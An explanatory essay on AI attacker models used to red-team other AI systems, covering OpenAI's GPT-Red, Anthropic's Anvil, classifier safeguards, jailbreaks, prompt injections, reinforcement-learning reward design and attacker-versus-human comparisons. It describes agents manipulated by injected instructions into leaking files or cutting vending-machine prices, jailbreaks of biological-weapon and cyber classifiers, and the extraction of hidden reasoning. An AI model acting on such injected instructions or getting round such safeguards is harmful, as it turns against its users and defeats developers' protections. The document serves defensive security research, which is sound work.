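# Should we build AI systems whose job is to defeat other AIs' safeguards?

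## What an attacker model is and what it attacks

An attacker model is an AI system trained or set up to make another AI system, the target, break its rules. Developers build attacker models to test their own products. A company that offers a chatbot may forbid it to help with biological weapons, for example, or to send a customer's files to a stranger. The company adds safeguards, meaning anything that stops an AI system from doing what its developer forbids. It then attacks those safeguards itself, or pays someone to, so that it can repair weaknesses before a hostile user finds them. Attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses is called red teaming, and people used to do nearly all of it by hand. In 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced an attacker model called GPT-Red, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, announced one called Anvil. *Blue-teaming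 AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes Anvil as using Claude to search for ways past the safeguards of Anthropic's own models.

The better an attacker model is at testing, the more dangerous it would be in the wrong hands, because it would find the same flaws for a criminal that it finds for a developer, including those human testers miss. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), explains that the company deliberately trains malicious capabilities into GPT-Red and keeps it separate from the models it deploys so that hostile people cannot reach those capabilities. A weak attacker model would be safe to share, but nobody would learn much from it. Whether a developer should build a strong one depends on what it finds that people would not, and on what happens if it leaks.

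### The layers of safeguards

Most large commercial models have several safeguards. For example, Anthropic says it protects its model Claude Fable 5 with model safety training, classifiers, offline monitoring and access controls.

In safety training, also called refusal training, the developer changes the model itself by training it on examples until it declines certain requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that Claude learns in this way to refuse questions about producing biological weapons. The knowledge stays in the model, though, and an input unlike anything in the training may still bring it out.

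A classifier is a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic's first prototype withstood thousands of hours of human red teaming, but it also refused many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power. An updated version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that flagged just 0.05% of real traffic. Human testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that gets detailed answers to all of the test questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Because the testers were human, the result doesn't show how the classifiers would hold up against an AI attacker.

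Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this a safety margin. For Fable 5, it made the margin wider than for earlier models and accepted that more innocent users would have requests blocked.

In offline monitoring, staff or programs search the records of past use for signs of abuse. This happens too late to stop a harmful answer, but it can expose someone who has been trying for days. Access rules set who may use which model, and for what. They help because a classifier works from the text of a request, which doesn't reliably show who sent it. For example, security professionals routinely do penetration testing, in which they break into a client's computers by agreement, but a criminal could send the same request. Anthropic expects to block that kind of work on Fable 5 until it can better limit access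 to people it knows to be legitimate.

An attack on the finished product has to get past all of these layers. An input that gets the model to comply still fails if a classifier blocks the answer. Tests of the bare model and of the whole product can therefore give very different results, so readers of any success figure need to know which one the testers attacked.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

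A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, from a user that gets a target past its safeguards. Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot that discusses a new detective novel but has been told never to name the murderer. If a reader asks for the name under some pretext and the chatbot gives it, the reader has jailbroken the chatbot.

A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, intended to turn the agent against its user. (An agent is a model that acts through tools such as a browser or an email account.) Suppose someone asks an agent to look up a dentist's opening hours, and a prankster has added a line to the dentist's web page instructing AI agents to answer in rhyme. If the agent then reports the hours in rhyme, nobody is harmed, but a stranger has changed what the agent does without the user's consent.

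In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, while in a prompt injection the user is the victim of a third party who may never have touched the system. OpenAI gives the serious example of an email or code repository containing an instruction to upload private files to an outside server. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) points out that jailbreaking aims at severely unsafe answers, while an injection can aim at anything the user did not want, even a reply in the wrong language. That makes injections harder to screen for by subject, because a request to forward a document is ordinary when it comes from the document's owner.

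### What counts as an attacker model

Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI define the problem formally. The target is a model M that takes a prompt p and produces a response y. The attacker is a second model, A, which produces p. A judge R, which may be a model, a program or a person, judges from the response whether the attack succeeded. In their version, A also receives a goal g, so the attack is p = A(g), the response is y = M(p), and the verdict is R(y). The aim is to build an A that produces many attacks that succeed according to R and differ from one another.

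A is an attacker model because it writes p itself in order to get M to break a rule. Many attacker models, including GPT-Red, also read M's response and try again, but a model that writes one attack per goal and never sees the outcome would still qualify.

Four other things are also called AI red teaming and are easy to confuse with attacker models. The simplest is a fixed list of test prompts, which a model may have helped write. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), a study of AI agents, had a language model generate test cases and then froze a selection of them into a benchmark. Every target gets the same prompts, so a fixed list is useful for comparing targets but poor at finding new weaknesses. Lists also become less effective over time. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried 7,826 harmful requests and found that the two models had almost completely neutralised fixed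 disguises, while attacks that adapted to the target's replies still got through. A developer who had run only the fixed attacks would have greatly overestimated how well the models were protected.

A scanning tool is software for running tests on AI models. One example is garak, an open-source program from the chip company NVIDIA. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) shows how to point it at a model and run a chosen group of probes. Microsoft's PyRIT is a broadly similar toolkit. Such a tool may include an attacker model. HackAgent, the open-source toolkit used in the study of the two Anthropic models, runs an attacker model against a target and scores the replies, as the full paper, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), explains. A user could replace the attacker model with a stronger one without changing the rest of the tool.

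Reduced-safeguard models are versions of a model that the developer runs with some or all of the safeguards off. Testers don't need to attack them, because they comply with forbidden requests, and instead use them to learn how much harm the safeguards prevent. Anthropic has given government testers versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions models that ran without cybersecurity safeguards for a similar reason. An attacker model can also be a reduced-safeguard model, because a model that refuses to write attacks can't do the job, and the obvious fix is to remove its refusals.

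The last related kind of model is one for breaking into ordinary software, such as OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, which the company offers to approved defenders. It targets programs with bugs, whereas an attacker model targets another AI system with rules. The distinction is less clear when the target is an agent, because an agent is a language model wrapped in ordinary code. *AgentXploit* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming system that audits an agent project's code as well as attacking the running agent. The audits found eight vulnerabilities beyond those the system's makers were scoring, including conventional flaws such as insecure configuration.

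### A hard case: the ordinary chatbot

Someone opens an ordinary chatbot and asks it to write a jailbreak. Has the chatbot become an attacker model?

A chatbot that only writes text for a person to paste somewhere is not an attacker model, because it has no target and gets no verdict. It is a writing aid, and the person is the attacker. If the same person connects the chatbot to a target, gives it a goal and a judge, and leaves it running, they have set up an AI system to make a target break its rules. That system fully meets the definition, even though the chatbot's weights have not changed.

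It is common to use a general-purpose model as the attacker. *AutoRedClaw* generates its attack scenarios with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was chosen for its all-round ability, and Anvil runs on Claude. To find out what GPT-Red's special training had added, OpenAI compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5, a general model that had only been instructed to attack. In ten scenarios where the attacker tried to make a coding agent leak sensitive data, GPT-Red succeeded more often and used less text. Ten scenarios is a small test, but OpenAI designed the comparison on the assumption that GPT-5.5 with instructions was also an attacker, only a weaker one.

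The definition therefore covers two different kinds of attacker model. A model trained to attack has its skill in its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone who copies the weights file also copies the skill. When someone instead sets up an existing model to attack, much of the skill comes from the instructions and the surrounding program, and the underlying model may be one that anyone can rent. Securing the weights protects the first kind much better than the second.

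### Attack success rate

Researchers in this field nearly always report results as an attack success rate, which can be measured per attempt or per scenario. The per-attempt rate is the share of attacks that succeed. The per-scenario rate is the share of test scenarios in which the attacker succeeds at least once within the allowed number of tries. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios in one test against GPT-5.1, and in 0.05% of attempts at one type of attack against the later GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model is much harder to beat, but part of the gap between these figures comes from measuring success differently.

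How much the counting matters follows from a short piece of arithmetic. Let each attempt succeed with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success in k tries is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 1%) and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts (k = 100), the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

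| Success rate per attempt | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Even with a 0.05% success rate per attempt, an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 1,400 attempts. A program can easily make that many attempts, though typing them by hand would be a lot of work. The HackAgent study generated hundreds of thousands of attempts.

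Real attempts are not independent, however, so the formula's estimate can be too high or too low. It is too high when success depends on the scenario. Suppose the target never yields in 99 of 100 scenarios and always yields in the other. The success rate per attempt is 1%, and by the formula a hundred tries at each scenario should beat about 63% of the scenarios, but they will beat only one. The estimate is also too high, though by less, whenever some scenarios are harder than others. Attackers also repeat themselves. Beutel and colleagues note that earlier attacker models, once they had found something that worked, tended to produce nearly identical attacks, which add little to the chance of success.

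Treating repeated tries as independent underestimates an attacker that learns from them. In *AgentXploit*, the attacking agent could watch what the target did and revise its injection up to 50 times per task. It succeeded in 79.2% of tasks, compared with 41.5% for attack templates that people had written in advance. But 50 independent tries with about a 3% chance of success each would also give 79.2%, so we can't tell from that figure alone whether the agent learned or just had many tries. To distinguish the two, a tester would have to publish the success rate at each successive try.

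On a live service, the defender can also respond to attacks. A company that notices a thousand failed attacks from one account can close the account to stop any more from it.

A lenient judge inflates the attack success rate, so *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* had three judge models vote again on every apparent success. A target that does nothing scores perfectly because it never breaks a rule, but it is useless. *AutoRedClaw* therefore also records how often the agent finishes the user's legitimate task.

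### Early history, 2022 to 2024

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "red team" to the US armed forces of the 1960s, where the red side modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union. Early red teaming of language models relied heavily on people, and one exercise at Anthropic produced a public collection of 38,961 attacks. The idea of training a model to do this work goes back to Perez and colleagues in 2022. According to Beutel and colleagues, Perez's group used reinforcement learning, rewarding the attacker whenever a classifier flagged the target's reply as toxic. The resulting attacks worked but were very similar to one another. Simply asking a model for attacks produced plenty of variety but few successes. Much of the work of the next two years aimed to make attacks both varied and successful. In 2024 Hong and colleagues added a term to the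 training that discouraged repetition, and Samvelyan and colleagues generated attacks with a search that resembles natural selection. Later that year Beutel and colleagues split the task into generating varied goals and training an attacker to reach them. They also extended automated red teaming from jailbreaks to prompt injections, which they believed nobody had done before.

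## How attacker models are built

Developers build attacker models in two main ways. OpenAI trained GPT-Red to attack, while Anthropic built Anvil, a program that repeatedly runs Claude, an existing general model. Both follow a cycle in which the attacker proposes an input, the target answers and a judge scores the result. The scores change the weights of a trained attacker, but they change only what an agent like Anvil tries next.

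### The training loop

Trained attackers learn by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs, gets a score for each and becomes more likely to produce whatever scored well. One round might go like this:

1. The trainer gives the attacker a goal, such as getting a shop's chatbot to reveal a confidential discount code.
2. The attacker writes several attacks aimed at that goal.
3. The target answers each of them.
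4. The judge scores each answer.
5. An algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights so that the high-scoring attacks become more probable and the low-scoring ones less.

The trainer then moves on to other goals and repeats the round.

For the last step the algorithm needs some way to decide which scores are high. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a study from Microsoft, used a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same goal. If attempt i scores r, the group's average score is μ and the standard deviation is σ, then

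advantage of attempt i = (r − μ) / σ

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the attacker tries four times to get the discount code, and one attempt scores 1 while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If three attempts had succeeded, each success would have got only +0.58, so a rare success changes the weights more than a common one.

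If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every score equals the average and the attacker learns nothing from that goal. It learns only from goals that it reaches on some attempts but not others, and much of the design work described below is meant to keep supplying it with such goals.

Many attacks take several messages, which makes it harder to tell which ones worked. In an earlier system called SEMA, the attacker wrote all its messages before seeing any replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues let the attacker read each reply before writing the next message, and they scored each turn separately. A message that drew a refusal therefore scored close to zero even if the conversation later succeeded. With a single score at the end, the algorithm would have reinforced the useless messages along with the useful ones.

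### What the reward has to contain

An attacker trained only to succeed may learn to do so in ways that are no use to the developer. A more complete reward has terms for success, variety and validity. In simplified form:

R = V × (S + λD)

S is success, the judge's score from 0 to 1 for how fully the target's answer meets the attacker's goal. V is validity, which is 1 if the input is a genuine attempt at the goal under the rules of the test and 0 otherwise. D is variety, a score from 0 to 1 for how much the attack differs from the attacker's other attacks, and the weight λ sets how much variety counts. Real systems combine these terms differently, and some leave one out.

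Without S, the attacker could score well by writing varied, well-formed text that never beats the target.

Without V, the attacker could get credit for something that is not an attack on the stated goal. It might ask the shop's chatbot for the discount code printed on the home page, and a judge that only checks for a code in the answer would report a success. Bullwinkel and colleagues found a related problem in longer conversations, where their attacker often began answering the harmful request itself instead of getting the target to answer it. They set the score for the attacker's own message to zero whenever that happened.

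Without D, the attacker tends to find one attack that works and repeat it. The table compares three invented attackers, all of whose attacks are valid. The repeater succeeds in 90% of its attempts, but the attempts are nearly identical. The explorer succeeds in 60%, with attacks that differ widely. The scatterer never succeeds and never repeats itself. The last three columns give each attacker's average reward for different values of λ.

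| Attacker | Success (S) | Variety (D) | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeater | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Explorer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 1.05 | 2.40 |
| Scatterer | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

The repeater wins when variety earns no reward. The explorer overtakes it once λ exceeds 0.375, so the explorer wins at 0.5. The developer would normally prefer the explorer, because the repeater's many successes probably all expose one weakness. If λ exceeds 1, however, the scatterer outranks the repeater despite never having beaten the target. One remedy is to count variety only in attacks that succeed, but then the attacker gets no reward for exploring while it is still failing.

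Some recent open research does not reward the attacker for variety. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, an NVIDIA study by Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), used a reward with three levels. The attacker got a low reward for output too garbled to contain an attack, a slightly higher one for a well-formed attack that failed, and a high one for a well-formed attack that succeeded. The researchers measured variety afterwards, but they encouraged it through the training instructions instead of the reward. A much larger model wrote many specific examples of each goal and different ways to present a request, and the researchers combined these into 36,220 instructions to vary the attacker's starting point.

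The reward in the Microsoft study also had no term for variety, and the attacks grew more and more alike as training went on. This is expected because training makes a successful attack more likely to appear in the next group, where the algorithm reinforces it again. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two recent techniques meant to prevent this collapse, but neither solved the problem. They warn that a target trained against such an attacker may not hold up against unfamiliar attacks.

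Adding up several scores also causes a technical problem. If success scores vary between 0 and 1 while validity scores barely change, differences in the total will mostly reflect success. The Microsoft team dealt with this by putting each kind of score on a common scale within its group before adding them.

### When every attack fails at first

An attacker model early in training may fail every attempt against a well-protected target, so all its scores are equal and it can't learn from them. NVIDIA's small reward for failed attacks that are well formed helps a little, because it teaches the attacker to produce proper attacks. The Microsoft team's separate score for the attacker's message also helps and gives more detailed feedback, based on whether the message stays on the goal, follows the assigned strategy and makes sense.

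*Auto-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses weakened versions of the target. An attack that fails against the real target may still work on a weakened version, and the algorithm can treat that attack as closer to succeeding than one that fails against both. The attacker also searches over general strategies, whereas many earlier methods filled in fixed templates. It drops strategies early if they largely duplicate others, which gives it some variety. Liu and colleagues report success rates up to 16.63% better than those of existing methods, though a typical gain would be smaller.

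Attacker models can also fail at first by refusing to attack, because most of the models researchers start from have had safety training. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models trained to reason step by step often identified the task as adversarial and censored their output, so they added a further score to discourage this. Padmakumar and colleagues deliberately started from an ordinary safety-trained model, Qwen3-8B, and reinforcement learning still made it a better attacker.

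The Microsoft team found that models with their refusals removed do not automatically attack well. Removing refusals makes a model comply with requests to attack, but it does not add the skill to carry them out. A freely available model without refusals is therefore a less complete attacker than it may sound, at least until someone trains it or builds good tools around it.

### New goals and a new judge

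The judge limits what an attacker can learn. Most earlier attackers trained against a content-safety classifier, a model that recognises material such as hate speech or instructions for crimes. Padmakumar and colleagues point out that an attacker trained this way might learn only to make targets produce profanity, even though the classifier can detect other kinds of bad behaviour. The classifier is also likely to do badly with newer problems, such as an agent that leaks data.

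The researchers wanted an attacker that could pursue any goal described in a sentence, even if nobody had yet built a way to detect success. They took their goals from garak, NVIDIA's scanning tool, but withheld its ready-made prompts. For each training goal, a large model wrote a rubric (a list of criteria for deciding whether the target had done the forbidden thing), and a judge model applied it. In some runs, the target also served as the judge.

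The final test used goals that the attacker had not seen in training, and garak's own detectors replaced the rubrics. NVIDIA's trained attacker still beat the original Qwen3-8B, which had the same detailed instructions. An attacker can learn to satisfy a particular judge without really beating the target, but if this one had learned only that, its advantage should have shrunk or vanished under the detectors. The test was fairly large, with 29,400 instructions for the unfamiliar goals, although the models under attack were small by commercial standards.

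### Self-play

An attacker that trains against one fixed target will eventually beat it nearly every time and stop learning. In self-play, the target trains too, so it keeps getting harder to beat. OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside a varied set of defender models. It rewarded GPT-Red for causing a valid failure, such as a successful prompt injection, and rewarded the defenders for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.

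Both parts of the defenders' reward are necessary, because a reward for resisting alone could teach them to ignore every email and web page. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained attacker and defender together in a similar way and published the details. If the judge gives an attack the score a, the attacker's reward for success is a and the defender's is 1 − a, so one side's gain is the other's loss. They also trained the defender on harmless requests and scored those answers for helpfulness, so a defender that refused everything would score very badly on them despite resisting every attack.

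Each of OpenAI's training scenarios has a threat model that defines what GPT-Red may control and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red might control part of a file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool.

An attacker model's task should limit what the attacker controls and define success precisely enough for a judge to check. For example, the target might be an agent that sorts a user's email. The attacker controls the text of one incoming message, and it succeeds if the agent forwards a private file to a stranger. If the attacker could also write the user's instructions, it could order the agent to forward the file. The agent would be right to obey, since users may send their own files wherever they like, and the attacker would succeed without exposing any weakness. Limiting the attacker to the incoming message prevents this.

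The two sides also have to stay roughly matched. In the Microsoft study, the researchers froze one side while they trained the other, and swapped them after a set number of steps. They trained the attacker alone first, because otherwise the defender could get so far ahead that the attacker would have nothing to learn from. *AdvGame* (2025), an earlier system with separate attacker and defender models, used a different learning method because its developers had found GRPO unstable for joint training. The Microsoft result suggests that GRPO can work if the attacker is trained first and the scores are carefully separated, but the attacks still lost their variety.

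*Self-RedTeam*, another system from 2025, uses a single model as both attacker and defender. This removes the need to train a second model, and the defender practises resisting the attacks it is best at producing. But deploying the finished defender would presumably mean deploying the attacker too, since they share weights. OpenAI's design avoids this problem because GPT-Red is a separate model that the company can keep private.

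Scale is the largest difference between GPT-Red and the open research. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as it used for some of its largest post-training runs. (Post-training is the stage when a developer shapes the behavior of a model that has already learned from a huge body of text.) The company calls this unprecedented for a purely safety-related purpose, but gives no figure in dollars or chip-hours. In the six months before GPT-Red, OpenAI had trained a series of weaker attackers, using more computing power each time. By comparison, the attackers in the Microsoft and NVIDIA studies had between 7 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), small enough for a university laboratory to work with.

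It is therefore hard to know whether GPT-Red has the problems found in the open studies. OpenAI says that GPT-Red has to find stronger and more diverse attacks as the defenders improve. That is plausible, because defenders learn to resist a repeated attack, and a single trick is less likely to beat a varied collection of them. But the attacker in the Microsoft study faced the same pressure, and the variety of its attacks still collapsed. OpenAI's announcement includes no measurement that would show whether GPT-Red's attacks stayed varied.

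### An agent built on a general model

In February 2026, Anthropic set out to build an automated red-teaming system. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its completed safety commitments, the company wanted a method that would match or exceed the combined findings of the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report weaknesses. Anthropic had a technical approach in mind but only moderate confidence that it would work. It set a deadline of January 2027 and declared the goal complete on October 6, 2026.

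智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's technical post about Anvil, describes how the system works. Anvil, which grew out of an earlier Anthropic tool called the Investigator Agent, starts many separate Claude sessions that attack the target model and its classifiers in parallel. Researchers can choose to give the sessions starting strategies. Each session sends a request, reads the response and uses it to revise the next request.

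The report attributes Anvil's performance mainly to Claude's own ability to reason and act as an agent. It mentions no training specifically for attacks, but doesn't explicitly rule it out. If there was none, what Claude discovers in one session doesn't change its weights, and helps later sessions only if the program or a researcher saves it and passes it on.

When sessions run separately, one that gets stuck on a hopeless idea can't mislead the others. But several sessions may waste effort on the same idea, because no session has access to the others' work. Starting strategies probably reduce this duplication by sending sessions in different directions, which is part of what a variety term does in training.

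The tools around the model also matter. Anthropic compared Anvil with its previous best automated system on 124 cybersecurity tasks, giving both a similar attack budget. Anvil succeeded on 118 and the older system on 75. The older system could return to an earlier point in a conversation and try again, but it had no tools for checking the classifiers' scores or exploring complex strategies. 智东西 doesn't specify whether both systems ran on the same version of Claude, so a better model may account for some of the improvement.

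Access to classifier scores also gives insiders an advantage, since someone attacking the public product would normally see only whether an answer came back. A weakness that Anvil finds in a day could take an outsider much longer to find, even with an equally good model. This advantage is a reason for a developer to build its own attacker.

### Cost, dependence on the base model, and what a thief could take

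A trained attacker costs a lot upfront and less for each attack afterwards. An agent has no training cost but needs a powerful general model for every session. In OpenAI's test against a coding agent, GPT-Red used less text than GPT-5.5 instructed to attack, so training can make each attack cheaper. If training costs F and saves s per attack, the developer recovers the training cost after F/s attacks. With invented figures of $2 million for training and $1 saved per attack, that would take two million attacks.

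In one campaign, Anvil ran about 649 sessions and sent about 132,000 requests, or roughly 200 per session. A campaign of that size would be far too small to justify the training in this example. But a company that wants to train its products on attacks needs far more of them, and OpenAI wanted GPT-Red largely for that purpose. Anthropic, by contrast, may have only hours or days to test before a launch, while it expects real attackers to spend weeks or months looking for weaknesses afterward, 智东西 reports. An agent that needs no new training run suits that schedule.

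The agent design also depends more directly on the base model. Anthropic found that Anvil's success rate usually rose with the strength of the Claude model running it. The company can therefore put a better Claude model into Anvil and probably get a better attacker immediately. A trained attacker would need another training run to benefit from a better base model.

It isn't clear which design produces the stronger attacker for the same money. GPT-Red beat an instructed GPT-5.5, and the Microsoft team found that its trained attackers needed more than willingness to attack. Both results favour training, but neither comparison included an agent that had Anvil's tools and could make thousands of requests. GPT-Red has mainly attacked through prompt injections and Anvil through jailbreaks of classifiers, so their published results don't show which is stronger.

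The designs also differ in what a thief could steal. OpenAI's attacker stores its skill in a set of model weights. In the Microsoft study, the skill is stored in a smaller add-on. The researchers trained it without changing the original model, and could switch it off to get the original back. Because the original is public, anyone who obtained the add-on would have the whole attacker.

Anthropic has Anvil's program, its starting strategies and its records of attacks that worked. For one line of testing, Anthropic collected 79 saved sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. Reusing them cut an evaluation from about a day to three hours. A thief who took only the program would still need a capable model willing to run it. An ordinary Claude account would not be enough. When Anthropic left the safeguards on for the Claude model doing the attacking, they blocked as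 many as 97% of sessions, usually at the first request. The saved attacks might be more immediately useful to a thief, but only until Anthropic fixed the weaknesses they exploit.

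## Do attacker models find more than human testers?

The case for building attacker models depends on their finding weaknesses that people would miss, or would find only after a product is in use. OpenAI and Anthropic have both had people and attacker models attack the same targets, and the models outperformed the people by wide margins. The results are good evidence that attacker models are faster than people. The evidence that they find kinds of attack people wouldn't is weaker, and in one of Anthropic's comparisons the people used more kinds of attack than the model did.

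### GPT-Red and the prompt-injection contest

To compare GPT-Red with human red-teamers, OpenAI ran an internal copy of a prompt-injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues described in 2025. GPT-Red and the humans separately attacked GPT-5.1 in the same scenarios. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the humans. OpenAI had not trained GPT-Red on these scenarios or goals.

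These are per-scenario rates, so they depend on how many tries each side had, which OpenAI's announcement doesn't give. The formula for repeated attempts shows how much this could matter. Suppose every attempt, by a person or by GPT-Red, has the same small chance of success, p. The people make k attempts at each scenario and fail in 87% of scenarios, while GPT-Red makes m attempts and fails in 16%. Then

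(1 − p)^k = 0.87 and (1 − p)^m = 0.16

m / k = ln 0.16 / ln 0.87 ≈ 13

An attacker with no more skill than the human testers could therefore have reached 84% by making 13 times as many attempts. The true multiple would be higher because some scenarios are harder than others, but a program can easily make that many more attempts than a person. GPT-Red may well be more skilled too. Whether its results came from skill or from the number of attempts matters little to a developer who just wants the weaknesses found. It matters more for predicting what a patient criminal with simple software could do, since that person could match GPT-Red's number of attempts but not its skill.

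GPT-5.1 was also a fairly easy target. It was several versions old when OpenAI published the result in July 2026, and OpenAI didn't start training its products against GPT-Red's predecessors until GPT-5.3. OpenAI's technical paper reports that GPT-Red also reliably broke later models up to GPT-5.5, so its success wasn't limited to one old target. But we can't tell from the contest whether GPT-Red's lead over human testers would grow or shrink against a well-defended model.

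An early version of GPT-Red provides better evidence that attacker models find attacks people miss. It discovered a whole class of prompt injections that OpenAI's team had never seen, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*. These attacks succeeded against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. OpenAI had already used human red-teamers on its models, and they had apparently missed a weakness this large. Someone outside the company may have known about it, since criminals have no reason to publish what they find.

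OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on two working agents but didn't compare it with human testers on either. One was Vendy, an Andon Labs agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the system and a simulated copy to practise on. It then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. The experiment shows that attacks developed on a copy can work on the real system, but it doesn't show whether a human tester could have done the same. On the other agent, a coding assistant, OpenAI compared GPT-Red only with an instructed GPT-5.5.

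### Anvil and the bug bounty

Anthropic aimed to match or exceed what all of its bug bounty participants together could do against the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons. It explained that it might one day have to stop attackers more sophisticated than any it could imitate with its existing tests, including state-sponsored groups with large teams. To judge success, it would write a report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the bounty's.

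Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) gives the results that led the company to declare the goal met. Anthropic gave Anvil the same eight questions about biological weapons that human participants had worked on in bounties that ran between April 20 and September 11, 2026. It tested Anvil against three generations of the classifiers in its products, which made 24 pairings of a question with a classifier. Anvil beat the best human submission in 23 pairings and matched it in the other. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

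The 24 pairings are not independent, because each question appears three times and a weakness in one generation of classifiers may survive into the next, so it is more cautious to count by question. Only one pairing was level, so Anvil must have won against all three classifiers on at least seven of the eight questions. If Anvil and the human testers had been evenly matched, its chance of winning those seven questions would have been about 1 in 128, which makes luck a poor explanation.

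A more serious possibility is that Anvil did better because it made more attempts. Comparing each side's best result favours whichever side tried more often, just as the tallest person in a large town is usually taller than the tallest in a village. But 智东西's account of Anthropic's technical post reports that, for the same number of requests, the jailbreaks Anvil found were more severe on average than those the human testers found, which answers much of this objection. Anvil also produced three universal jailbreaks that did better than the best two candidates from the latest bounty, both on average and in the worst case, although five jailbreaks are too few to conclude much from.

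The human side was weaker than the phrase "all of our bug bounty participants" suggests. Anthropic's programme has hundreds of participants, but in one bounty against the biosecurity classifiers, the testers worked a total of 430 hours over more than seven weeks. Together they averaged about 60 hours a week, as much as one and a half full-time employees. They found a high-severity jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others.

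Anvil clearly met the standard that Anthropic set. It is much less clear whether it would keep the company ahead of a state-sponsored team, which could employ dozens of full-time specialists and give them attacker models. The reported comparison covers only biological weapons, while the original goal also included chemical weapons.

### Eleven successes that became two

In cybersecurity, a jailbreak has to get the target to carry out a long task in a simulated environment without triggering its classifiers, not just give an answer. Anthropic first tried Anvil on four benchmarks, including ExploitBench V8, a set of 41 tasks built around old bugs in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Anvil got a protected version of Claude Opus 5 to complete most of the tasks. The hardest tasks, which were in ExploitBench, took an average of about 2,800 messages each, more than most people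 would have the patience for.

Anthropic then brought in outside experts. It chose six tasks and four versions of its models, which again made 24 pairings. The experts tried 22 of these and reported success in 11. After examining the records, Anthropic rejected nine of the 11 because the experts had used a second model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run the attack code. Anthropic's definition requires the protected target to complete every step itself.

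The rule makes sense as a way to measure a safeguard. If an unprotected model wrote the attack code, the result doesn't show that the target's safeguards failed. Similarly, if a hospital hires someone to test the lock on a medicine cabinet, and the tester gets most of the pills from a pharmacy across the street, the hospital has learned that the pills are easy to get, but not that the lock is weak.

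But the rule is less suitable for estimating harm, because a criminal who wants working code will use several models to get it. If the protected model contributed a part that the weaker one could not have produced, its safeguards failed in a way that matters, even though the attempt doesn't count under the strict definition. The nine rejected successes might include such cases. If the experts didn't know about the rule when they started, they had no reason to avoid a second model, and the count of two would understate what they could have done.

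Under the strict definition, the experts succeeded in two of 22 pairings, or 9%. Anvil succeeded in all 24, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours to reach its first success in each. It also completed tasks that the experts had failed to complete, drawn from ExploitBench and a set involving the Firefox browser. Anvil would still have led if Anthropic had accepted all 11 of the experts' successes, because that would have raised their rate to only 50%.

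Like the nine rejected attempts, Anvil probably includes a less protected model that could in principle do some of the target's work. Anvil's attacker, a Claude model, presumably runs with its safeguards off, since they would otherwise block most of its sessions. Anthropic counts Anvil's successes as valid, meaning that the target did every step, but an outside reviewer would want to check the records of those successes as closely as Anthropic checked the experts' records.

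When human testers fail to find an attack, a developer can no longer conclude that there is little to find. In one cybersecurity exercise, two outside teams spent more than 225 hours and sent over 42,000 requests without finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Anvil's success on tasks that had defeated the experts suggests that this result should not reassure developers much. The two results don't contradict each other, because a universal jailbreak is harder to find than an attack on a single task.

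### The first leak of hidden reasoning

Anthropic's third comparison concerned the reasoning a model produces before it answers. Anthropic hides some of this reasoning from users and uses classifiers to stop people from extracting it. Its researchers wrote problems in mathematics, science and programming, then measured how much of the hidden reasoning an attacker could get the target model to reveal. They counted a leak as serious if it passed a threshold set in advance.

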